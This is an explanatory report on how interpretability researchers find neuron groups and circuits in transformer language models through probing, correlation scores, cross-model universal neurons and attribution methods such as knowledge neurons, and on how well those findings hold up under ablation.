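# Neuron groups and circuits in language models: how clustering, correlation, attribution and ablation identify them, and how well the results hold up

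## Neurons, groups and circuits: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It contains many small computing units called neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many recent studies, has about 459,000 of them.

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often explain a behaviour by naming a small part of the network. This may be a neuron group, a set of neurons thought to serve one function together, or a circuit, which also includes the connections through which its units produce the behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the choice between a singular and a plural verb to a circuit of roughly a hundred neurons. The credibility of such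 a claim depends on how the researchers chose the neurons and how they tested them.

### Inside a transformer layer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result on, so every token carries a running total, which researchers call its residual stream. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the total after layer $i$ is

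$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. In "The keys by the door", it can copy something about "keys" into the stream of "door", which is where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". The MLP works on each token's vector separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, liken the streams to rivers and the two outputs to tributaries. The waters merge by addition, and little gets lost as long as the tributaries point in mostly different directions. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (softmax)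 converts them into probabilities.

The neurons sit in the MLP. Leaving out constant terms, and writing $x$ for the vector that the block takes from the residual stream, the computation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

$K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are their $i$-th rows, and $f$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron supplies one term of the sum. It "reads" the stream through the dot product of $x$ with $k_i$, which measures how much of the direction $k_i$ the stream contains. Applying the nonlinearity gives the neuron's activation, $h_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$. The neuron then "writes" by adding $h_i v_i$ to the stream. For example, if a neuron has $k = (1, -1)$ and $v = (0, 3)$ and $f$ is ReLU, an input of $(2, 1)$ gives an activation of 1, so the neuron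 adds $(0, 3)$. An input of $(1, 2)$ gives a dot product of $-1$, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing.

Llama and most other recent models use a gated version of the formula. As Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, the activation becomes a product,

$$h_i = (x \cdot g_i)\;\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot k_i),$$

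with a second reading vector $g_i$ and a smooth relative of ReLU. A gated neuron can therefore have a negative activation, in which case it subtracts its vector from the stream. It can also respond to a combination of two directions, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that most neurons do read two distinct directions.

In this report, a neuron is the number $h_i$, taken after the nonlinearity $f$ and before multiplication by $V$ (the down-projection). You could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. The MLP's hidden layer can't be rotated this way, because $f$ acts on each coordinate separately. Arora and colleagues suspect that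 this is why their circuits were about a hundred times smaller when measured at the hidden layer than at the MLP's output. Older work uses the word more loosely. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply "neuron" to any single dimension of the output of any component, including attention heads.

### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed an interpretation of the MLP formula that later work still builds on. It treats $k_i$ as a key that matches some pattern in the text, $v_i$ as the value stored under that key, and the activation as the weight given to that value.

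*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* tested whether individual neurons respond to recognizable patterns in text. The study sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these fragments and found at least one for every sampled neuron. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to fragments ending in "substitutes". Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, while those in the upper layers more often responded to topics.

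The evidence that value vectors store predictions was weaker. If they do, a value vector's top-ranked token should match the word that follows in the neuron's strongest example. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers, and the rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper ones. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the matches are clearly not just coincidence. But for more than 96% of neurons, the simple account, in which a neuron detects a pattern and predicts the next word, fails even on the neuron's own strongest example.

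### Why researchers study groups

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Geva's students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as widespread in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

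Under the strict definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly *and* intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour for both. Counting the patterns that activate a neuron tests only the first condition, and even for that the count can mislead. A neuron that is active on both the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money looks polysemantic, but it may only be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to a dataset of ambiguous words and found that about 57% of the activating input pairs for flagged neurons shared a word form and did not involve a different concept. Some scores therefore overstate polysemanticity, although it is a real problem.

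The other reason is that one function often requires many neurons. In Geva's model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the same pattern when they intervened on neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found no task on which changing one neuron changed the answer as they predicted, and effects appeared only when they changed hundreds at once.

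That does not always hold, however. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fifty questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found that rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Huang's test was harder, because an activation copied from another input had to produce that other input's answer. For example, copying the value for the year 2000 into "the year after 2023" had to give 2001. In Arora's test, the state only had to replace the right answer.

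Functions may depend on groups of neurons, but Sajjad and colleagues point out that there are too many possible groups to remove each one and see what breaks. A single layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples, and the groups of interest are far larger than three. Every practical method therefore uses a shortcut to guess which groups are worth testing.

A group is just a set of neurons, so identifying one doesn't show how its neurons connect to each other or to other groups. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a high estimated influence on the answer, picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense to a human reader, and sorted those into six groups, including a pair of "Texas" neurons and a few "say a capital" neurons. When they suppressed the "Texas" pair, the model answered with another state's capital. These results fit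 at least two mechanisms. The "Dallas" neurons might activate the "Texas" neurons, which then push the model towards "Austin", or both groups might push towards "Austin" independently. Removing the "Dallas" group would also deactivate the "Texas" group only under the first mechanism.

A circuit consists of nodes (neurons or other units) and directed edges that represent the influence of one node on another. Describing a circuit is a much bigger claim than identifying a group of neurons, because it also specifies how they influence each other. A thousand neurons allow roughly half a million edges, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

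### Three questions about a neuron

Methods for finding groups select neurons by different criteria. Correlation methods identify neurons whose activity tracks some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. The most common clustering methods group neurons that are active on the same inputs. Attribution and ablation identify neurons that the model's output depends on. Attribution estimates this dependence, usually from gradients, while ablation measures it by altering the neuron's activity.

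The answers can differ greatly, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a model has to continue "The dog" with "is" and "The dogs" with "are", and only three of its neurons are active. The fourth column gives what each neuron adds, per unit of activation, to the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

| Neuron | Activation on "dog" | Activation on "dogs" | Push towards "are" | Result of setting it to zero |
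|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| B | 0 | 1 | +4 | "is" for both |
| C | 1 | 1 | −2 | "are" for "dogs", a tie for "dog" |

The intact model correctly predicts "is" for "dog", which scores −2, and "are" for "dogs", which scores 4 − 2 = +2. Neuron A tracks plural nouns perfectly, but no later part of the model uses the direction it writes in. A correlation method would rank A and B equally and discard C, because C has the same activation on every input. A clustering method would group A and B, since they are always active on the same inputs. Ablation would drop A and keep B and C, because C produces the default "is" that B overrides for plural nouns.

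Units like neuron A also occur in real models. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how Pythia-70M, a very small open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that more features respond to plural nouns than affect the verb. Their units were sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns from the model's activations, rather than neurons. They also found an asymmetry like the one between B and C. Removing the plural features made the model produce singular verbs, whereas the singular features had a weaker effect. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

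Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. Huang's experiments illustrate the difference with 300 GPT-2 XL neurons for which GPT-4 had written highly rated explanations. The explanations predicted when a neuron was active with an F1 score of only 0.56 (1 would be perfect). On most tasks, using them to find neurons that affect the output worked about as well as picking neurons at random.

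In the same experiments, Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by how well their activity correlated with the target words. This worked much better than choosing neurons using the explanations or at random. Correlation with a property is therefore decent evidence that a neuron matters, but it isn't proof, as neuron A shows.

### Measuring dependence

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero or the neuron's average over many texts, and running the model again. The choice of value matters. Neuron C's average is 1, so replacing its activation with that average would change nothing. Researchers often measure the damage to performance using the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one, averaged over a set of test inputs.

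Let $N$ be all the units in the part of the model under study. For any set $S$ of those units, let $m(S)$ be the logit difference when the model keeps $S$ and the researcher ablates the rest of $N$. Then $m(N)$ belongs to the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ to the model with all of $N$ ablated. A group $G$ is necessary to the extent that removing it hurts, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it alone does not:

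$$\text{necessity: } m(N) - m(N \setminus G) \text{ is large;} \qquad \text{sufficiency: } m(G) \approx m(N).$$

Whether a group is sufficient depends on $N$. If $N$ contains only MLP neurons, every attention head still works normally during the test, so the group is sufficient only in combination with those heads.

Raw logit differences are hard to compare between tasks, so Arora and colleagues, like earlier circuit studies, rescale them. For a circuit $C$,

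$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness score} = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and its ideal value is 1. The completeness score is the share that remains when only the circuit is ablated, so its ideal value is 0, despite the name.

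Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with only the circuit kept, and 1.2 with only the circuit removed. The gap between the full model and the fully ablated one is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8, and the completeness score is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2. The circuit alone recovers 80% of the gap, but the rest of the model still recovers 20% without it, so the circuit leaves out components that can contribute to the task. Barez and colleagues list this as a standard weakness of such explanations, since an analysis can find a real causal pathway and overlook others that run alongside it.

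The two scores need not add up to 1, as they do in this example. If two neurons can each do a job alone, keeping only one gives a faithfulness of 1, and removing one gives a completeness score of 1 because the other still does the job. Each neuron is then sufficient but not necessary. If the job needs both neurons, both scores are 0 for either one, and each is necessary but not sufficient. If a study reports only one of the scores, readers can't tell these cases from simpler ones.

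Even together, the two scores can make a circuit look better than it is, because they are averages. In the dog example, the intact model favours the right verb by 2 on both prompts. If neuron B is treated as the whole circuit and the other neurons are set to zero, the margin is 4 on "dogs" and 0 on "dog". The average is still 2, so faithfulness is 1. If only B is set to zero, the margins are −2 on "dogs" and +2 on "dog", which average 0, so the completeness score is 0. Both scores are perfect, even though B alone produces no preference between "is" and "are" on "The dog".

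## Correlation: choosing neurons by what their activity tracks

To choose neurons by correlation, a researcher runs the model on some text, records the activations and compares them with labels, such as each word's part of speech. The method scales easily to every neuron because it doesn't require intervening on the model. However, it gives a perfect score to neuron A from the dog example, which tracks plural nouns but affects nothing.

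### Ranking neurons with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) used probes to rank neurons in translation models. The models were LSTMs, a type of network that transformers have since replaced, and a "neuron" was one of about 2,000 dimensions of the network's internal state.

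They ran 20,000 sentences through a trained model, recorded the activation vector $z_i$ for each word, and used an automatic tagger to give the word a label $l_i$, such as its part of speech. They then fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weight for every pair of neuron and label, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

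The first term is small when the probe predicts the labels well, and the other two penalise large weights. Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons for each label by absolute weight, largest first. To rank neurons for the whole set of labels, they took the top neurons for each label that together made up a few percent of its total weight, then raised the percentage step by step and added the new neurons to the end of the list.

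The penalties determine whether the probe finds isolated neurons or groups. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, so only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, and the best sum is 2. The first penalty (L1) is 2 whether the weights are (2, 0) or (1, 1), so the probe may well drop one of the neurons. The squared penalty (L2) is 4 for (2, 0) but only 2 for (1, 1), which favours keeping both. On its own, L2 would leave nearly every neuron with some small weight, so the list would have no natural cutoff. The elastic net, which uses both penalties, sets most irrelevant weights to about zero and keeps correlated neurons together. However, the neurons it adds this way are near-duplicates, which don't necessarily work together.

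To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept the top or bottom 10% of neurons, set the rest to zero and tested the same probe again. On English parts of speech, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8% with the top neurons and to 15.8% with the bottom ones. But a new probe trained on only the bottom 10% reached 80.6%, compared with 89.1% for the top 10%. The lowest-ranked neurons therefore contained most of the information too, and did badly in the first test because the original probe had given them small weights.

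A probe can also score well by recognising individual words, since guessing each word's most frequent tag already gets 91.6% in this task. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* with a control task, which assigns each word a random label that a probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In BERT, an early transformer, a probe on all 9,984 neurons (here, dimensions of the layers' outputs) had a selectivity of 14 points. A probe on the best 400 had a selectivity of 32 points, with almost the same accuracy on the real task, about 96%.

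Their results also show that a ranking can matter a lot for one property and very little for another. When they kept only 20% of BERT's neurons, the top-ranked ones gave 90% accuracy on parts of speech and random ones gave 28%. On a harder task, labelling each word with its syntactic role, the top-ranked neurons gave 75% and random ones 71%. Information about syntax was apparently so widespread that almost any large sample of neurons would work nearly as well.

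Ranking neurons by raw probe weight undervalues those with large activations, because a neuron whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same influence on the probe. Sajjad and colleagues recommend an easy fix, which is to rescale all neurons to the same variance first. They also point out that probes need labelled data, which limits probing to properties that someone has annotated.

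A more serious problem is that these checks remove neurons only from the probe's input. The language model still runs with them, so the checks can't show whether it needs them.

### Language neurons

Newer work on large models often skips the classifier and computes a score for each neuron directly. A popular choice is Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced to find neurons that respond to particular languages. For neuron $j$ and language $k$, let $p_j^k$ be the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's activation is positive. Dividing by the sum over languages gives a distribution $\tilde p_j^k$, and the score is its entropy:

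$$\mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \log \tilde p_j^k .$$

The entropy is low if the neuron is active mostly on one or two languages, and highest if it is equally active on all of them. Here are four made-up neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | English | French | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| F | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0074 | 0.31 |
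| G | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

For neuron D, the probabilities add up to 0.80, so the normalised distribution is (0.025, 0.05, 0.925) and its entropy is 0.31. Neuron F gets the same score although it is almost never active. The original method excludes such neurons by requiring a probability above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, and then selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons that several languages share can still pass as "language-specific". *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that the choice of cut-offs also strongly affects the result. In that study, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had to be active on more than 55% of the tokens of at least one language.

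In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. In Llama, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons and Chinese had 681, and they shared few of them with languages that use the Latin alphabet. The neurons could be responding to related vocabulary and grammar, or just to the writing system. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, supports the second explanation, so a "Chinese neuron" may be responding to Chinese characters rather than to the language itself.

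Gurgurov and colleagues also tested whether the neurons control the language of the output. They asked six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in every language. While the model answered, they suppressed the neurons for the question's language and increased each target-language neuron's activation by its average on that language. Llama answered in the target language 42% of the time when they used the top 1% of neurons, and 55% with the top 5%. The neurons clearly influence the choice of language, but the intervention often failed, especially for languages that probably make up little of the training data.

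LAPE only records whether an activation is positive, which is a problem for neurons like G. Suppose G's activation is around 1 on English and French and around 5 on Japanese. It distinguishes Japanese perfectly and still gets the worst possible score. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full distributions of activation values. If $p_j^k(v)$ is the density of neuron $j$'s activation in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

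$$S_j[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_j^k(v),\, p_j^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv ,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. For G, English and French overlap almost completely, and Japanese overlaps with neither. The method splits the languages into two clusters so that the largest overlap between the clusters is as small as possible. It assigns the neuron to the smaller cluster, and keeps the neuron if that largest overlap is under a strict cut-off. The main experiments apply this to the gate activation, $\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot k_i)$, which is only one of the two factors in $h_i$.

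The study tested both methods on seven languages by replacing the activations of a language's neurons with their average over the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972. On Wikipedia text, replacing the new method's neurons harmed predictions in their own language 4.9 times as much per neuron as replacing LAPE's. The difference was largest for English, where replacing LAPE's neurons did no measurable harm but replacing the new method's raised the loss by 1.47, cutting the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about four. Between 63% and 72% of these neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so a count of positive activations misses them. On a multiple-choice reading test, replacing the new method's neurons lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points and replacing LAPE's lowered it by 2.8,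 with almost no change in other languages.

The new method did worse on Chinese, where its single-language neurons had practically no effect. It had assigned most Chinese neurons to a group shared with Japanese, and replacing that group damaged both languages. The two languages share many characters, so this result is again consistent with neurons that respond to a writing system.

It also matters where activity is measured. The full product $h_i$ is positive about half the time in every language, because its second factor can have either sign, so LAPE has few differences between languages to use. When the study selected neurons by $h_i$ but still intervened on the gate, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere fell from 23 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 274 to 194 for the distribution-based method.

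### Neurons that recur across models

Correlation can also identify neurons without labels. If a similar neuron appears each time you train the same kind of model, it probably does something useful. Dalvi and colleagues trained three translation models on different data and ranked the neurons of one model by their highest Pearson correlation with any neuron in the others, computed over the same sequence of words.

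This time they removed neurons from the translation model itself. Setting the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking to zero lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons in the order given by their part-of-speech probe did less damage than following the cross-model ranking, but more than following it in reverse. So the translation model used some of the probe's neurons, but it relied more on those at the top of the cross-model ranking.

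The main study of this kind on transformers is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights and compared every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens. The best of nearly 100,000 candidates will correlate with almost anything to some extent, so they subtracted a baseline. For neuron $i$ and a set $M$ of other models, the excess correlation is

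$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture of all the neurons in a layer. The mixtures contain roughly the same information as the neurons. A high excess therefore means that the match involves a particular neuron in the other model, and that the layer as a whole doesn't explain it.

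Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they don't claim a principled basis for that threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. The models in each comparison had the same architecture and training data, which favours finding matches, but at least 95% of neurons still had no close counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most behaviours. A function could still recur in every model but be spread over a different set of neurons in each.

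The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to one word or piece of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one dedicated neuron. Others track the position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. Near-duplicates are common, and 105 neurons respond to the marker at the start of a text.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on only a few neurons and did not ablate the universal group as a whole. One of these neurons, in the last layer, has almost no direct effect on which token scores highest. Forcing its activation up made the model less certain but left the ranking of the correct token mostly unchanged. They compared it with twenty random neurons from the last two layers. They had noticed this neuron because of its large weights, so the result provides little evidence about selecting neurons by correlation. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) report in *Universal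 Neurons in GPT-2* that ablating universal neurons in five copies of GPT-2 small had a significant effect on the model's predictions. They also found that the same neurons tend to remain universal as training continues, especially in deeper layers.

### Information that the model does not use

Antverg and Belinkov made the best-known case against choosing neurons with probes. They noticed that researchers used the same probe to rank neurons and to judge the ranking. When the probe did well with its top-ranked neurons, researchers took this as evidence for the ranking, although it might only have meant that the probe was good.

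To separate the two, they studied multilingual BERT, in which each layer outputs 768 numbers per word, and swapped rankings between probes. A linear probe ranks neurons by weight, as in Dalvi's work. A Gaussian probe assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve and adds the most informative neuron at each step. Antverg and Belinkov also introduced a ranking that needs no classifier, which they call Probeless. It averages the activations over all words with a given grammatical value, such as past tense, and ranks neurons by how much these averages differ:

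$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')| ,$$

where $q(z)$ is the vector of averages for the value $z$. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of them, one probe could beat the other while using a random or even reversed ranking, although the other probe had its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe was usually the more accurate, but it also memorised more. High accuracy in this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is any good.

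They then changed the neurons inside BERT and looked at which word it produced. If a ranking has found the neurons that BERT uses for tense, changing them should turn "makes" into "made". Getting "prepared" would mean that the change had destroyed other information too. Setting neurons to zero was useless for this purpose, since they could usually remove about 400 of the 768 in layer 2 without affecting the output. Instead, they shifted each selected neuron towards its average for the other grammatical value,

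$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\big(q(z') - q(z)\big),$$

with a larger coefficient $\alpha$ for higher-ranked neurons. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases. Zeroing the same number never did.

The Gaussian ranking had been the best for picking small sets of neurons to probe, but it was usually the worst for changing the output. Probeless usually did best at changing the output, despite mediocre results in the probing tests. For grammatical number in Spanish, in layer 12, Probeless achieved the intended change in 40% of cases with 80 neurons, compared with 23% for the linear ranking with 150 and 16% for the Gaussian ranking with 140.

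These results support the distinction between encoded and used information, but the test probably favors Probeless. The test shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between two averages, and Probeless selects the neurons for which this difference is largest. Its neurons therefore move the furthest, and they might have the biggest effect for that reason alone. The distribution-aware study of language neurons controlled for this by moving randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations as the selected ones. Loss in the target language rose by 0.013 for the random neurons and by 1.198 for the selected ones, so the distance moved explains almost none of the selected neurons' effect.

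Correlation can also give the wrong idea of what a neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2's late layers that reduce the probability of certain tokens, such as years. The neurons that suppress years are far more active when the next token is a year, so correlation alone would suggest that they help the model predict years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons correct the model's confidence when a year is plausible but not certain.

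### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A neuron that the model does use for the chosen property may have other uses too. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 (here, coordinates of a layer's output vector) that were most active for positive film reviews with the 30% most active for negative ones. The two groups shared more than 60% of their neurons, whereas two random groups of that size would share about 30%. Removing the neurons for one concept is therefore likely to damage others.

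They also found that a neuron's activations for each concept form a rough bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. So they assign a concept to a range of activations,

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma],$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on that concept. They set the neuron to zero only when its activation falls in this range. If a neuron averages 4 on sports news with a standard deviation of 0.4, the range is 3 to 5, and an article on business that produces an activation of 1 is unaffected.

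Researchers tried to remove one news topic at a time from Llama 3.2 3B, using 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. Zeroing whole neurons and zeroing only their activation ranges both reduced accuracy on the target topic by about 93 points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with whole neurons and 48 with ranges. Zeroing only the ranges also did much less harm to general language ability. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, from 7.0 to 8.0, while zeroing whole neurons raised it to 12.8.

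A 48-point loss on topics the method is supposed to spare is still poor. The range covers almost 99% of the target topic's activations, so a loss this large suggests that many activations for other topics also fall inside it. The separation was much better in GPT-2, which Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned for the classification tasks. On a dataset with 14 categories, accuracy on the categories they wanted to preserve fell by 15 points with whole neurons and by only 1.5 with ranges, while the target category lost about 80 points either way. Fine-tuning may have made the categories' activations more distinct. If so, ranges will help less with a general-purpose model, where removing one concept without damaging others would be most useful.

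### What correlation is still good for

Correlation can produce a shortlist of neurons with little compute. Probeless needs only averages and a sort, and one pass over the text can score every neuron for many properties. But the shortlist will contain many false positives. LAPE selected 4,587 language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the distribution-based method also selected 989 of them. Replacing these 989 damaged the target language about 200 times as much as other languages, compared with only 5 times as much for the remaining 3,598.

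Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. A monitor that flags false answers only needs activations that differ between true and false answers, so even a neuron like A would work. But the difference has to persist on new kinds of text, which is a problem for the "hallucination neurons" that a later section examines. Correlation between neurons can also be used to measure distance when clustering them.

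## Knowledge neurons: attributing a fact to a handful of neurons

Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributed to the model's output, so neuron A from the dog example would score zero. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used attribution to look for the neurons behind single facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They found about four neurons per fact, which they called knowledge neurons. Removing these neurons made the right answer noticeably less likely, but it is much less clear that they store the fact.

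### How the method works

Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). BERT, the model they studied, learned during training to fill in missing words, so they turned each fact into a cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The ParaRel dataset supplied an average of 8.6 wordings for each relation.

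They then scored every neuron on every prompt. Let $P_x(w)$ be the probability of the right answer to prompt $x$ when one neuron has the activation $w$ at the position of the blank, and let $P_x'$ be its derivative. If the neuron's normal activation is $\bar w$, its attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P_x'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha .$$

This is integrated gradients, a general attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. You can picture it as turning the neuron up from zero to its normal activation and adding up the changes in probability along the way. In practice, Dai and colleagues replaced the integral with an average over $m = 20$ evenly spaced points:

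$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} P_x'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar w\right).$$

Gradient times activation, $\bar w\,P_x'(\bar w)$, takes less compute than integrated gradients because it uses only the slope at the normal activation. It fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the neuron's activation is 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times activation gives 2 × 0 = 0, even though setting the neuron to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 0.5 because the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. It therefore gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full effect.

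Probabilities often level off like this, since a model that already gives "Dublin" a 99% probability can hardly raise it further. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) does use gradient times activation to find neurons for objects such as bears in an image-captioning model, but it applies the method to the logit, which doesn't flatten as the probability approaches 1.

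For a single neuron, the integral equals $P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$, which is the effect of setting that neuron to zero. You could measure this directly by running the model twice. Gradients save time because one backward pass gives the slope for every neuron at once. But the formula as written varies each neuron separately, which would require about 6.6 million gradient computations per fact for BERT's 36,864 neurons, with 20 steps and 9 prompts. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, so their program must have scaled many neurons together, presumably a whole layer at a time.

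Whether you scale neurons separately or together matters when they do the same job. Suppose the output is the sum of two neurons' activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so each scores 0 if you scale them separately. If you scale them together, the output reaches its cap halfway through the scaling, and each neuron scores 0.5.

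Dai and colleagues first kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score for each prompt. They then kept only those that passed this cutoff for more than 70% of a fact's wordings, or at least seven prompts out of nine. This should remove neurons that respond to the grammar or vocabulary of one wording. If a relation's facts averaged fewer than two or more than five neurons, they moved the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average fell in that range.

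The number of neurons per fact is small partly because the procedure adjusts its threshold until it finds two to five. The filter also can't remove a neuron that makes the word "Dublin" more likely regardless of context, because every wording of the fact has the same answer.

### The original experiments

Dai and colleagues applied the method to 27,738 facts from 34 relations. As a baseline, they scored each neuron by its activation and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

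| | Attribution | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability of the right answer, neurons set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in probability of the right answer, activations doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

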